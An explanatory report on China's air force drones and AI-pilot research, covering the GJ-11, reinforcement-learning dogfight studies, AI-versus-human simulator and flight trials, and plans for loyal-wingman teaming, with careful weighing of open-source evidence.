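# Unmanned Aircraft and Artificial Intelligence in China's Air Force

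## The air force's goals and the drones it already flies

The People's Liberation Army Air Force (PLAAF) is the air arm of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. It dates from November 1949 and includes flying units, surface-to-air missile units, radar troops and a corps of paratroopers. It already flies remotely piloted drones for reconnaissance and strike, and it wants artificial intelligence to take over some of the work of pilots and commanders. Chinese institutes and companies are developing software that can dogfight, unmanned combat aircraft such as the GJ-11 that accompany manned fighters, and swarms of drones that coordinate with one another.

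Much of the English-language research on the PLAAF comes from the China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force body that works from Chinese-language publications. Its main reference book is *70 Years of the People's Liberation Army Air Force*, which Kenneth Allen and Cristina Garafola published in April 2021. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Kenneth W. Allen and Cristina L. Garafola* (2022), they said their main aim was to give an overview of the service's strategy, organization, personnel and training. The book leaves out most discussion of aircraft because other works already cover the hardware, as CASI's director, Brendan Mulvaney, explains in the preface, which Erickson (2021) reprinted in *An Unparalleled Reference!*. It is therefore a source on the air force's goals and organization, but evidence on its drones has to come from elsewhere.

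### The "strategic air force"

For its first five decades, the PLAAF mainly defended Chinese airspace and supported the army. Its missions and capabilities were narrow through the 1990s and lagged behind those of other air forces in the region, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *China's Search for a "Strategic Air Force"*. Defense industry reform and steep increases in military spending began to change that late in the decade. In 2004, the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party body that commands the PLA, approved a strategy for the air force that combined air operations with space operations and attack with defense.

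The PLAAF uses "strategic" to describe an air force that can attack as well as defend, even far from its own bases, and can affect the outcome of a war in its own right. The word does not mean nuclear, as it did in the name of the US Strategic Air Command. The PLAAF also wants the prestige of a "strategic service" in a military that ground forces have historically dominated, as the Jamestown Foundation points out.

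Xi Jinping, China's leader and chairman of the commission, endorsed the goal on a visit to PLAAF headquarters in April 2014, when he told the service to balance defense with offense. *The Dragon's Wing*, an article on the PLAAF's strategy from the US Air Force's Air University, says Xi also clarified that year that the air force would command China's military space forces. But the PLA put most of its space units into a new Strategic Support Force at the end of 2015 and moved them to a separate Aerospace Force in 2024. The "space" half of the air force's formula therefore means working with satellites that another organization runs.

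The government put the change of mission into a public document in May 2015, the State Council Information Office's *China's Military Strategy* (2015), a defense white paper. As Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *China Releases White Paper on Military Strategy*, the PLAAF was to move from territorial air defense to a posture of both offense and defense, and to build up seven capabilities:

- strategic early warning, the detection of an attack at long range
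- air strike
- air and missile defense
- information countermeasures, which include electronic jamming
- airborne operations, the work of the paratroopers
- strategic projection, or moving forces over long distances
- comprehensive support, such as logistics and maintenance

Unmanned aircraft are a means to several of the seven capabilities on that list, especially early warning, strike and jamming, but are not listed as a capability of their own.

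At the Zhuhai air show in November 2018, the PLAAF set dates for its goals. It announced that it would cross the threshold of being a strategic air force by 2020, build a modern air force by 2035 and have a world-class one by mid-century. In 2021 its spokesman, Shen Jinke, declared that it had crossed the threshold. The air force both set that goal and judged whether it had been met, and it published no measure that outsiders could use to check the result.

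### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

PLA planners describe modernization as three overlapping stages. Mechanization equips the force with modern vehicles, ships and aircraft. Informatization (信息化) connects them, so a radar in one place can send target data to a missile in another and a commander can see both. Intelligentization (智能化) builds artificial intelligence and autonomy into weapons, command and training, so machines sort data, propose actions and in some cases carry them out.

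In October 2017 Xi told the Party's 19th congress that the PLA should basically complete mechanization and make major progress in informatization by 2020. He also set goals of basically completing the modernization of the armed forces by 2035 and making them world-class by mid-century. China's defense ministry said in November 2020 that the PLA had basically achieved mechanization. A month earlier, the Party's Central Committee had added a goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, and called for developing mechanization, informatization and "intelligentization", the adoption of AI, together. A unit may therefore receive its first digital data links and its first AI planning tools within a few years of each other.

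Intelligentization has no equally clear deadline. The 2017 speech set 2035 as the date for modernization as a whole. Wood and Kite (2025), writing for the US Army, give 2035 as the date when the PLA wants to be capable of "intelligentized" warfare, which is a reasonable reading of Chinese plans.

### Who decides: the three grades of autonomy

Military writers in China and elsewhere classify unmanned systems by the human's role in the "loop" from finding a target to attacking it. With a human in the loop, a person controls the drone and must act before it attacks. With a human on the loop, the drone carries out the task while a person watches and can intervene. With the human outside the loop, the drone acts alone once launched.

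A grade of autonomy describes a function more than a whole aircraft. Remotely piloted strike drones such as the GJ-2 normally hold their altitude, follow a route and return to base automatically, but have a human in the loop for every weapon they fire. Autonomy becomes contentious when software picks the target, and when jamming cuts the radio link and the aircraft must either go home or carry on by itself.

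Even PLA theorists who want very large numbers of cheap unmanned systems hold that people remain critical for command, planning and handling emergencies, according to *Achieving Victory Through Quantity*, an analysis by the US Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute. Other PLA writers on intelligent warfare agree. The analysis treats how much autonomy the PLA will allow as an open question.

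In a September 2025 article in the PLA's newspaper on the future of air combat, Chai Shan similarly predicted that full autonomy would take a long time to arrive. Derek Solen, who translated the article into English, found little new in it. A signed newspaper article is weaker evidence of policy than a white paper or a training regulation.

### The drones in service

The PLA first used unmanned aircraft in the 1950s, according to the China Aerospace Studies Institute. China's drones descend from the La-17, a Soviet jet-powered target for gunnery and missile practice. When Soviet help ended, Chinese engineers built their own version, the Chang Kong-1, which flew in the 1960s.

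The armed drones now in the air force are slow propeller aircraft with long straight wings. The first was the GJ-1, the air force's version of the Wing Loong I, which the state-owned manufacturer AVIC sells abroad. Chinese state media reported that the air force used an armed drone to fire missiles at ground targets in August 2014 during Peace Mission 2014, a multinational exercise in Inner Mongolia. The GJ-1's larger successor, the GJ-2, corresponds to the Wing Loong II, which first flew in February 2017. AVIC says the export model has a take-off weight of 4.2 tonnes, carries 480 kilograms of weapons under its wings and can fly for about 20 hours. The GJ-2 is similar in size and purpose to the American MQ-9 Reaper.

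A ground crew flies a drone such as the GJ-2 by radio when it is in line of sight and by satellite link when it is beyond the horizon. A turret under the nose carries cameras and a laser. The crew finds a target on the video, holds the laser on it and releases a missile that homes on the reflected light. The aircraft is suited to war against an opponent without air defenses. Because it is slow, has no stealth and depends on its data link, it would have to stay at a distance from a modern air force and watch or relay signals. The air force is therefore interested in faster, stealthier and more autonomous aircraft.

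Two other types only collect intelligence. The WZ-7 is a jet with a joined wing, built to fly high for long periods and watch the sea and borders. The WZ-8, which the PLA first paraded in October 2019, has rocket engines. A bomber releases it in the air, and it then crosses the target area at supersonic speed. In April 2023 the *Washington Post* reported on a leaked US intelligence document that placed WZ-8s at Lu'an air base in eastern China. According to the document, the PLA had "almost certainly" set up a unit there to fly them.

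These aircraft belong to regular formations. Over the past fifteen years the PLAAF has replaced most of its old divisions and regiments with brigades, and the reorganized units include drone units, according to the analyst Lawrence Trevethan, cited in *The Dragon's Wing*. After the military parade in Beijing in September 2025, the defense publisher Janes (2025) concluded that China appeared to be confirming that specialized air force and navy units had adopted several unmanned types already known to be in development. That conclusion is tentative because a parade doesn't show how many aircraft a unit has or whether its crews can use them.

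Wood and Kite write that the PLA uses drones for jobs including reconnaissance, communications relay, support to information operations, precision strike and logistics. They also report that the PLA has concluded from the war in Ukraine that future wars will require drones on a large scale. Their account covers all the services, though, and the air force's needs differ from those of the army, which needs small battlefield drones.

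### Finding the crews

A drone still needs people to fly it, operate its sensors, maintain its data links and analyze its video. On 23 July 2020 Xi visited the PLAAF's Aviation University in Changchun, where the service trains its pilots. He said that unmanned combat was profoundly changing the face of war, and called for more research on it, stronger academic programs in drones and faster training of people to operate and command them. State media presented the visit as encouragement, but Xi was also admitting that the supply of such people was not keeping up with the supply of aircraft.

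There are only modest signs of a remedy. The existence of the new units suggests that the PLAAF has found crews for them. The number of operators who graduate each year and the hours they fly would be much better evidence, but the air force publishes neither.

### Reading the evidence

Nearly everything outsiders know about these programs comes from open sources, and the sources differ in what they can establish.

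State media are the largest source of information about these drones. Footage of a drone taking off from a military runway is good evidence that the aircraft flies and that the military operates it. But editors choose what to show, and they rarely report failures, dates or numbers. Some of the coverage is meant for foreigners. *What the PLA Air Force Says About Itself* (Allen and Lafferty, 2023) treats the defense ministry's English-language site, China Military Online, as a channel through which the PLAAF signals its capabilities and intentions abroad. Claims on that site are better evidence of what the service wants others to believe than of what it can do.

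Technical journals give more detail about methods, such as how a team trained its software and against what opponent. Most of the work is done in simulation, and an author's post at a military university does not mean that any squadron uses the result. Patents are even weaker evidence of capability, because an inventor can file one without a working aircraft. Large numbers of patents can still help identify which institutes work on which problems, and CASI has surveyed Chinese inventions for drone swarms.

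Commercial satellite images can confirm that a type of aircraft was at a particular base on a particular day, and a series of them can show a unit growing. They don't show what software the aircraft run, so two drones parked beside a fighter might be its wingmen or might only share its apron. The defense ministries of Japan and Taiwan also publish reports of Chinese drones flying near their territory. These reports document real flights over open sea and usually identify the type of drone, but often omit the branch of the PLA that sent it.

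Air shows and parades produce the most striking pictures, which need the most careful interpretation. An exhibit may be a full-scale model, an export product that the PLAAF never ordered, or an aircraft already in service, and the placard seldom makes clear which. Foreign coverage tends to add to the confusion. The China Aerospace Studies Institute observes that even slight hints that the PLA is putting swarms and manned-unmanned teaming into operation attract considerable attention in the Western press.

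## Software that flies and fights: the AI pilot experiments

An AI pilot is a program that takes in the positions and speeds of its own aircraft and the enemy's and decides, many times a second, what to do next. Chinese engineers have tried several ways of building one. *无人作战飞机自主机动决策方法综述* (Luo, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews the field and covers mathematical solutions, programs that learn from data, and programs that use optimization to search for a good maneuver. Much of the recent work uses reinforcement learning, in which the program learns its tactics by trial and error.

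### Training by reward

At each step of a simulated fight, the program receives a state, which is a list of numbers such as the distance to the enemy and the angle between the two aircraft. It picks an action, such as a hard left turn. The simulator then moves both aircraft forward and returns a reward, a number that is positive for a good result and negative for a bad one. Over many fights, the program shifts toward the actions that led to more reward.

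A good move often brings a reward only much later, so the program learns to maximize the discounted return, the sum of γ^t r_t over the whole fight. Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 0.99, the reward for a win is +1 and the reward for a loss is −1. A win at step 50 adds 0.99^50, or 0.605, to the return. A loss at step 30 adds −0.740, a larger amount because it comes sooner. A maneuver with an even chance of either outcome therefore has an expected return of about −0.07, and a program that could break off the fight for a score of zero would learn to do so.

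If the designer sets γ to 0.9, a win 50 steps away counts for only 0.005 of its full value, so it will have little effect on what the program learns unless the designer adds smaller rewards along the way.

Training also requires an opponent. In self-play, the program fights copies of itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace and never becomes too easy. But the program may become very good at beating its own tactics while remaining weak against opponents that fly differently.

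Designers also decide how much of the flying to hand over to the program. In *Interpretable DRL-based Maneuver Decision of UCAV Dogfight*, Han, Cheng and Lv (2024) let the program choose only among eight basic flight maneuvers, and a conventional control law then moves the aircraft's controls. This gives the program far fewer options to explore and lets a person see which maneuver it picked, but it also prevents the program from developing new basic maneuvers.

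### A missile duel in simulation

The last of those three authors, Lv (or Lü) Maolong, is an associate professor at the PLAAF's Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an. He also led a more ambitious study of missile combat at ranges where neither pilot can see the other. *An Autonomous Decision-making Method for Beyond Visual Range Air Combat* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pitted two simulated F-16s against each other, each with two medium-range missiles. Both sides flew the same aircraft so that differences in equipment could not explain the results. Four of the five authors are at the air force's university and the fifth is at a civilian one in Chengdu.

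The program's state includes the position, speed and heading of both aircraft and the relative position of up to two incoming missiles. The program first picks one of five commands (search, lock on, attack, evade or disengage) and then sets the details, such as speed, bank angle, whether each radar is on and when to launch.

The program gains 50 points for shooting down the enemy, loses 50 for being shot down and loses 20 for a draw. It gains 10 for locking its radar on the enemy, loses 10 when the enemy locks on to it, and loses 5 for every missile it launches, which discourages wasted shots. It also loses points for flying below 6,000 or above 9,000 meters, letting a missile come close or taking too long. Lv and colleagues set the discount factor, γ, at 0.9, which makes a kill 50 steps ahead worth about a quarter of a point in the present, so the smaller rewards must guide much of the program's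 behavior.

The team trained the program in two stages. They first wrote a set of tactical rules, used them in simulated fights and had the program imitate the resulting choices for 200 rounds. The program then went through 500 rounds of self-play, with its opponent frozen for stretches to provide a stable target. For comparison, the team trained another program with a deep Q-network, an older method that estimates the return from each available action. The new program won about 80 percent of its training fights after 150 rounds and ended with 57 percent fewer draws than the comparison program.

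In the main test, each of the two programs fought each of ten rule-based opponents 120 times, for a total of 2,400 fights. Three opponents preferred to attack, three preferred to defend, and four balanced the two. The new program won more than 70 percent of its fights against six of the ten. It won 63 percent against opponent 9, which patrols more than 45 kilometers away and does not attack first, and the older program did better against that opponent. With 120 fights, the true rate behind that 63 percent could plausibly be anywhere from about 54 to 72 percent.

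The team describes in detail one fight that shows what the program had learned. The rule-based opponent detected the program first, locked on and fired at about 65 kilometers. The program kept approaching, and at 55 kilometers it fired its first missile while the opponent fired its second and last. The program fired again at 45 kilometers, guided that missile for as long as it safely could, and turned away before the range fell to 30 kilometers. The opponent began its escape too late. The program's sequence was sensible by the standards of human tactics, which is unsurprising because it began by imitating human rules.

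The program is still far from ready for a real cockpit. It fought no human pilots, and its ten opponents came from the same framework of rules as the teacher it had imitated, so they resembled what it had trained on more than an enemy air force would. Lv and colleagues write that such rules have a limited ability to adjust their tactics. They also mention that jamming and weather complicate real combat, but their equations for radar range have no term for either. Every fight was one against one. The experiment ran on an ordinary laptop processor, and the journal's page for the article lists the second author as a master's student. The work is therefore better evidence of what the air force teaches its engineers than of a program close to service.

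### The Tianxing Cup

Results like these are hard to compare because each team builds its own simulator and opponents. A contest tests everyone's software under the same rules. The air force has held at least one, the "Tianxing Cup" Intelligent Air Combat Algorithm Challenge, which appears in a survey of PLA technology contests by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

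The software fought one on one, at medium and short range, with no human pilots. Teams from military and civilian research institutes, universities, state-owned enterprises and private companies registered, 306 in total. Registrations are not a count of working programs, but they show that the air force can draw on people far outside its own academies. The contest also lets the organizers see hundreds of approaches to one problem without paying to develop any of them.

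CSET found the results announcement among PLA documents from January 2023 to December 2024. The survey also includes some events from 2025 but lists no second round of the cup. Its summary does not name the winners or give their scores. The survey also covers contests in areas such as unmanned land and sea vehicles, drone swarms, defenses against drones and cybersecurity.

### Human pilots in the simulator

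The best-known match between software and a fighter pilot took place in the United States. On 20 August 2020, a program by the small company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot, callsign "Banger", five to none in simulated dogfights. It had qualified through three days of simulated fights among eight teams, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the event. These AlphaDogfight Trials were part of a program by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build pilots' trust in autonomous combat software.

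Chinese commentators noted the result and its limits within days. *美军F-16顶级飞行员在模拟空战中被AI完败* (Zhang, 2020), an article in the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, quoted the military expert Zhang Xuefeng, who still considered the trial a kind of war game. The simulator gave the program data on its opponent, while the human had to find it by eye on a screen. Both sides could use only guns, which he thought favored the program, because modern weapons automate much of the work and would narrow its lead. He thought AI might do better beyond visual range, where humans also depend on sensors. He also asked whether the hardware would stay reliable in violent maneuvers, and how delay and jamming would affect a program that ran on the ground and steered the aircraft by data link.

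The five straight wins are weaker evidence than they seem. If a program wins each fight with probability p, and the fights are independent, it wins five in a row with probability p^5, which is 5 percent when p is about 0.55. Five wins in five fights therefore show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the true win rate is above about 55 percent. Showing that it is above 90 percent, at the same confidence, would take 29 straight wins. Even the 55 percent figure overstates the evidence, because one pilot flew all five fights in a single event, so they were hardly independent. The fights also reveal little about how the program would do against other pilots.

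The closest Chinese counterpart became public in June 2021 in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the armed forces. Du Jianfeng, who commanded an air force brigade in the Central Theater Command, praised an AI opponent that his pilots fought in simulators and that had reportedly been in use for years. One of the pilots, Fang Guoyu, was a group leader who had done well in a recent air combat exercise. Fang recalled that the program was easy to beat at first but improved using data from each session. He then worked out a new tactic and won by a small margin, but in the next session the program used the same tactic and beat him. *Global Times* retold the story in English, and The War Zone relayed it in *Chinese Pilots Are Also Dueling With AI Opponents In Simulated Dogfights*.

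*PLA Daily* did not describe the scenarios, identify the simulated aircraft, or report what each side could see, the rules of the fights or how many there were. In *Chinese air force applying artificial intelligence to air combat training*, an article for Janes, Tate inferred from the context that the fights were mainly at close range, with guns or short-range missiles. It is also unclear how the program acquired Fang's tactic. It might have retrained on recordings between sessions, or its developers might have added the maneuver by hand. The second explanation is plausible because Tate reports that the brigade's own pilots had helped develop the system along with unnamed research institutes.

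The only result described in any detail is that Fang won once and then lost, which isn't enough to show that either side was better. The program's stated purpose was to train pilots, and Du called it a valuable opponent for honing his unit's skills. To do that, it only has to be good enough to exploit pilots' mistakes and force them to try something new. An opponent that copies a pilot's best tactic after one session would be very useful for training, even if it could never fly a real aircraft.

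It is unclear how widely the air force has adopted such opponents. More recently, Halldale's *China Links Virtual and Real Fighter Training* (August 2026) reported that the PLAAF had introduced simulation platforms for its J-20, J-16 and J-10C fighters. A pilot on the ground controls a virtual aircraft, which joins pilots in the air during training. Software could in principle replace the pilot on the ground, but the report is about human pilots.

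Claims of victories in simulation have continued. SOFX's *China's 'Red Eye' AI Defeats Human Pilots in Dogfight Simulations* (2025) covers a study from the Northwest Institute of Mechanical & Electrical Engineering in Xianyang, published in a journal on gun launch and control. The study adds another research group to those making such claims but brings the technology no closer to use in an aircraft.

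### From the simulator into the air

A Chinese team at the China Aerodynamics Research and Development Center, a PLA institute in Sichuan, has also tested an AI pilot in real flight. The test became widely known through the South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report*, which names Huang Juntao as the team's leader. The journal record of the underlying article, *Air combat maneuver decision-making test based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), spells his name Jiangtao Huang and lists him as corresponding author, with Sheng Zhang as first author. The journal received the manuscript on 8 October 2022, so the flight took place before then. The article was published online on 24 February 2023.

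An onboard AI pilot flew one small fixed-wing drone, and a person on the ground flew another by remote control. According to the South China Morning Post, the human made the first move, and the AI countered it and got behind the human's drone. The human dived, hoping to make the AI follow and crash, but the AI waited in position for the human to pull up. The human then tried a rolling scissors, a sudden slowing and change of course meant to make a pursuer overshoot. After about 90 seconds, the team ended the fight because the human could not shake off the AI.

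The program ran on an onboard Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small commercial computer module, and made 1,000 decisions a second. This was an achievement because a small drone has little room for computing and the program had to cope with real air and imperfect sensors. Huang's team concluded that the flight had proved that the technology was feasible from an engineering standpoint. They acknowledged that the AI still had to train in simulation on a large computer on the ground, and hoped its successor would learn during flight.

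Some of the coverage made the experiment seem much more significant. FLYING's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* correctly explains that both aircraft were small and unmanned, but its picture shows "Banger" in the F-16 simulator at the American trial. A reader who saw only the headline and the picture could easily conclude that Chinese software had beaten a fighter pilot in a jet. The human was steering from the ground and, unlike a pilot in a cockpit, could not feel the aircraft's motion or look over a shoulder for the enemy.

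The newspaper describes one fight and does not report how many took place. By the same arithmetic as for the American trial, one win in one fight shows only that the true win rate is above 5 percent. The winner's developers also decided when the fight was over and could choose which fight to write about. Huang's team designed the decision-making software to be independent of any particular airframe, so according to the newspaper it could operate on almost any fighter in the PLA. Moving it to a heavier, faster jet with missiles would require new training and extensive testing, and the team has not shown that the skill would carry over.

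American software was flying a full-size fighter before the Chinese article came out. In December 2022 it flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified for research, on numerous test missions, including close-range combat against computer-generated targets, while a human pilot on board supervised. In September 2023 the same aircraft flew under AI control against an F-16 with a human pilot, as Lv and colleagues note in the introduction to their study. The US Air Force did not announce who won. The South China Morning Post later wrote that American test pilots had taken their dogfighting AI into the air while China was still flying drones against drones.

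That later article was about a different obstacle, trust. A neural network gives no reasons for its choices, and a pilot's life may depend on them. The aerodynamics center has kept working on the problem. *Intelligent flight control test of unmanned aerial vehicle* (Quan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Zhang Sheng and Huang, reports a test of neural-network flight control on a drone. It identifies confidence in such "black box" models as the main obstacle to practical use. Flight control is a more basic task than dogfighting, because it means making the aircraft follow commands rather than deciding what the commands should be, yet two of the people behind the drone fight were still publishing on how to validate it in 2026.

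An unverified report also describes a J-16 testbed for AI under the name "Intelligent Victory". The J-16 would suit the purpose because it is a two-seat fighter, so a safety pilot could ride along and take over, as on the American flights. This makes the report plausible, but the testbed should not count as a Chinese equivalent of the X-62A until there is a dated flight or published test data.

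## Unmanned combat aircraft and their use with manned fighters

The aerodynamics center's dogfighting program flew in a small drone. The air force has a much larger unmanned combat aircraft, the GJ-11, and has filmed it flying beside manned fighters. The air force wants such aircraft to serve as loyal wingmen, which accompany a manned fighter and carry out tasks that its crew assigns. This is a form of manned-unmanned teaming, in which manned and unmanned aircraft share information and tasks on one mission.

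### The GJ-11

The GJ-11 is a flying wing, a jet with no tail and almost no separate fuselage. Tail fins reflect radar strongly, so an aircraft without them is harder to detect, but it is also less stable, and its flight computers have to correct it constantly. The air intake is on top, the rear is flat and all the weapons fit inside the belly, according to Global Times' *State media new footage offers rare, multi-angle look at GJ-11 drone* (2026). With the intake on top, the wing hides the engine's fan blades from radars on the ground.

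The air force has published no range, price or production figures for the GJ-11. Global Times' *PLA's drone family expands as state media details GJ-11's combat capability* (2026) cites the military expert Zhang Xuefeng, who put its take-off weight at more than 10 tons and its wingspan at or above that of some light fighters. At that weight, it would be more than twice as heavy as the export model of the GJ-2. Another Chinese commentator, Song Zhongping, said that it has radar-absorbing coatings, but Satam (2026) points out in *Our Best Look Yet at China's GJ-11 UCAV* that the footage alone can't establish what the coating is. Satam also thinks that the GJ-11 is a high-end aircraft rather than a cheap, expendable one.

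A much less stealthy prototype of the GJ-11 flew in 2013, according to TWZ's *China’s Stealthy GJ-11 ‘Mysterious Dragon’ Soars Out Of The Shadows*. A mock-up with a redesigned rear and a stealthier exhaust appeared at the Beijing parade in 2019. At the 2021 Zhuhai air show, reporters saw a GJ-11 with several guided bombs in each of its two open weapons bays. From 2024 onward, observers spotted several GJ-11s at Malan, a large test base in Xinjiang. Three more were at Shigatse in Tibet between 6 August and 5 September 2025, according to Army Recognition's *China showcases GJ-11 Dark Dragon at UMEX 2026*. Shigatse is an operational airfield near the Indian border, so the month-long stay suggests trials under field conditions, although satellite images can't show what the aircraft did.

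The air force announced in November 2025 that the GJ-11 had formally entered service, according to *人民空军新家伙来了！攻击-11隐身无人机亮相* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal China.com. A year later, state television reported the aircraft's first live-fire strike, which hit with the first shot. Two of the operators, Shi Xiaoran and Fu Ting, belonged to the first group of women the air force trained to fly drones. Global Times does not give the strike's date, weapon, target or distance. The report is good evidence that a crew has released a live weapon from the aircraft, but one hit shows little about its reliability, and nothing in the account suggests that anyone was defending the target.

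According to the same report, the operators manage the entire flight from a cabin on the ground, which a transport aircraft can carry to the front. Training sessions there usually last more than six hours, and Shi and Fu converted to the aircraft in five months. So in the one mission that state media have described in any detail, people on the ground flew the GJ-11, and software did not choose the target.

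The navy has a derivative, the GJ-21, with folding wings and a tail hook. Its development did not appear complete as of early 2026, according to Janes' *China's Type 076 Sichuan takes on GJ-21 UCAV mock-up*.

### The formation flight of November 2025

The air force marked its 76th anniversary on 11 November 2025 with a 27-minute film. In one sequence, a GJ-11 takes off and joins a J-20 stealth fighter and a J-16D radar-jamming jet. Song called the three a perfect combination for breaking through enemy defenses. In such an attack, the J-16D would jam the radars, the J-20 would counter enemy fighters and the GJ-11 would bomb the missile sites.

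Foreign reporters disagreed about how much the film showed. Wei's *PLA shows first footage of Chinese GJ-11 drone working with crewed J-20* described the two aircraft as linked. Asia Times inferred a secure data link from the radio exchanges on the soundtrack and suggested that the J-20 could direct the drone. Chen's *China Shows Off GJ-11 Flying With Crewed Fighters, Teases New Platform* referred more cautiously to growing integration or a "potential teaming capability" for the Hongdu-built drone. The most careful reading, The Aviationist's *China Shows GJ-11 UCAV Flying with J-20 in First Public Clip* (2025), notes that the clip shows formation flying but no complex joint maneuvers.

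At least three methods of control would produce the same pictures. The GJ-11 could have followed a programmed route and held its distance automatically, its crew could have steered it from the ground, or the J-20 pilot could have taken over once it was airborne. The Aviationist found it unclear which of these happened. The radio exchanges don't show which method was used, because a fighter pilot can talk to a drone's ground crew as easily as to another pilot. State television later described operators who control the whole flight, which makes ground control the most likely explanation.

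Formation flying is still an achievement, because the drone has to hold its position accurately enough not to endanger a nearby pilot, and the air force has to trust it to do so. Teaming also requires that the fighter's crew can give the drone a task, receive what it finds and change the task during the flight. A film could document this by showing the drone respond to an order from the cockpit. Newdick (2026) reported in *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* that state media released more footage in November 2026 and again promoted the GJ-11's teaming, this time with J-16 and J-20 fighters.

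### Other possible wingmen

Several other Chinese aircraft could fly as wingmen, but there is less evidence that they have done so.

| Aircraft | Public status |
|---|---|
| GJ-11 | With a unit; flown in formation with manned fighters |
| Wingman types from the September 2025 parade | Displayed |
| FH-97A | Displayed; no public evidence of flight as of April 2025 |
| Sky Hawk | Flown, but not publicly with a fighter |
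| Converted J-6 fighters | Conversion explored; no public evidence of use as wingmen |
| Light dual-mode fighter | Displayed as models |

Satellite images revealed the parade's new drones before the event. TWZ's *New autonomous air combat drones look set to be unveiled* identified five designs, about 9 to 12 meters long with wingspans of 6 to 11 meters. Four of them seemed to have no tail. According to Global Times, the parade also included air superiority drones, which would fight other aircraft. Inside Unmanned Systems' *China Reveals Large New Stealth Fighter Drones, Collaborative Combat Aircraft* leaves open whether China wants them to accompany manned fighters or fight independently.

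The state-owned space conglomerate CASC presented its FH-97A as a loyal wingman. One of the drones towed on trucks through the parade had the outline of the FH-97 family, but with a single intake on top instead of the earlier two on the sides. NIDS, the Japanese defense ministry's research institute, thinks the redesign suggests deployment at scale. The redesign does show that someone is still funding the aircraft's development, but the parade display is not evidence that it is in production or has even flown.

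The Sky Hawk is a flying wing made by CASIC, a state-owned missile and space company. State television showed it flying in 2019, so it has progressed beyond a display model.

The J-6 is a supersonic fighter of 1950s Soviet design. In *China unveils light dual-mode fighter concept designed for both manned, unmanned operations* (Fan and Liang, 2026), the military expert Fu Qianshao says China has explored turning retired J-5s, J-6s and J-7s into targets or other unmanned aircraft. A converted J-6 has no stealth, but it is fast and the air force has already paid for it, so it is better suited to drawing enemy missiles than to staying with a J-20 for a whole mission.

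The Zhuhai air show that opened on 7 December 2026 featured new designs but offered little evidence of drones teaming with manned fighters. The GJ-12 drone and the J-20A, an improved single-seat J-20, appeared there for the first time, according to China Military's *Airshow China opens with advanced Chinese military equipment making public debuts* (2026). The day before the opening, Zhao (2026) reported in *Combat drones to star at Zhuhai show* that the China Academy of Aerospace Aerodynamics, part of CASC, planned to bring full-scale operational examples of upgraded CH-7 and CH-9 drones.

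State television also filmed two stealth drones on the showground without giving their designations. Even Fu, a Chinese expert who comments for state media, had to guess the purpose of one of them from its shape. It had a diamond-shaped body and looked to him somewhat like a loyal wingman, but he could see no weapons bay, and carrying missiles under the wings would spoil its stealth. He also found no camera windows, which made a reconnaissance role less likely, and suggested that it might be a stealthy target for training. The other drone, which has a V-shaped tail and an intake on top, had already appeared in the 2025 parade. Liang (2026) describes it as a potential wingman in *Two PLA Air Force stealth UAVs with undisclosed designations draw attention*.

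AVIC has shown models of a more unusual design, a small stealth "light dual-mode fighter" that one production line would build both with and without a cockpit. Fan and Liang give it a top speed of Mach 1.5, a ceiling of about 15,000 meters and internal space for about 600 kilograms of weapons. Fu expects a pilot in the manned version to command several unmanned ones. The pilot would know how the wingmen handle, and the unmanned version could carry extra fuel in place of the cockpit. These advantages are untested because no one has built the aircraft.

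### What the drone does and what the pilot does

Chinese writers argue for teaming manned fighters with drones because people and machines have different strengths. CNA's *The Race for Sixth Generation Fighter Supremacy* (2025) reports that they credit humans with experience, intuition, initiative and the art of command, and say drones cost less, feel no fear and can get close to a target. In all the concepts CASI has analyzed, the manned fighter is in command. It stays outside the range of enemy weapons and sends orders to drones ahead of it.

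In one concept, the drone finds the target and the fighter fires the missile. The fighter can leave its own radar off, which makes it harder to detect. The drone's demanding task comes after launch, when it has to keep tracking the target and sending updates until the missile's own seeker can take over. A missile that averages one kilometer per second needs 100 seconds to cover 100 kilometers, and in that time an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second travels 25 kilometers. If the link fails halfway, the missile flies toward a point that the target may have left.

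A drone can also attack radars and missile launchers before manned aircraft arrive, a mission that state television lists for the GJ-11. Attacking a fixed radar depends less on the data link, because planners can load the radar's position before take-off, and the drone could in principle complete the attack after losing contact. Mobile launchers are harder to attack, because a person or a computer has to find them during the flight and decide whether they are valid targets.

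PLA writers also want drones to scout, act as decoys and escort manned aircraft. A scout only has to survive long enough to report. A decoy has to attract attention, so an old fighter suits the job better than an expensive stealth aircraft. Escort is the hardest job, because a drone protecting a fighter has to react to an attack within seconds. It would need something like the air combat software that Chinese teams have so far tested mostly in simulation.

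The air force intends to command drones from the J-20S, a two-seat version of the J-20 that it paraded in September 2025. The pilot in front flies and fights, while the operator behind supervises the drones, coordinates target information and helps plan strikes on land and at sea. Chinese media reports, including *双座隐身战机歼-20S有多强 拓展未来空战模式* (2026), another article on China.com, describe a similar division of labor. According to 吳 (2026) in *中國全球首款雙座隱身戰機殲-20S擬指揮無人僚機改寫空戰*, a report for the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, the operator would assign missions, such as searching an area, rather than steer each drone by hand. 吳 adds that the real effect will depend on the reliability of the data links, the autonomy of the drones and progress in integrating the system.

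The argument for a second seat is that a lone pilot in a dogfight can't give drones frequent instructions. If the drones need very few, the second crew member has little to do. An animation from October 2022 showed a two-seat J-20 controlling three GJ-11s, but the fighter in the 2025 film had a single seat. The Aviationist inferred from this that single-seat fighters can also coordinate with drones. The film is weak evidence for this, since the J-20 pilot may only have flown straight.

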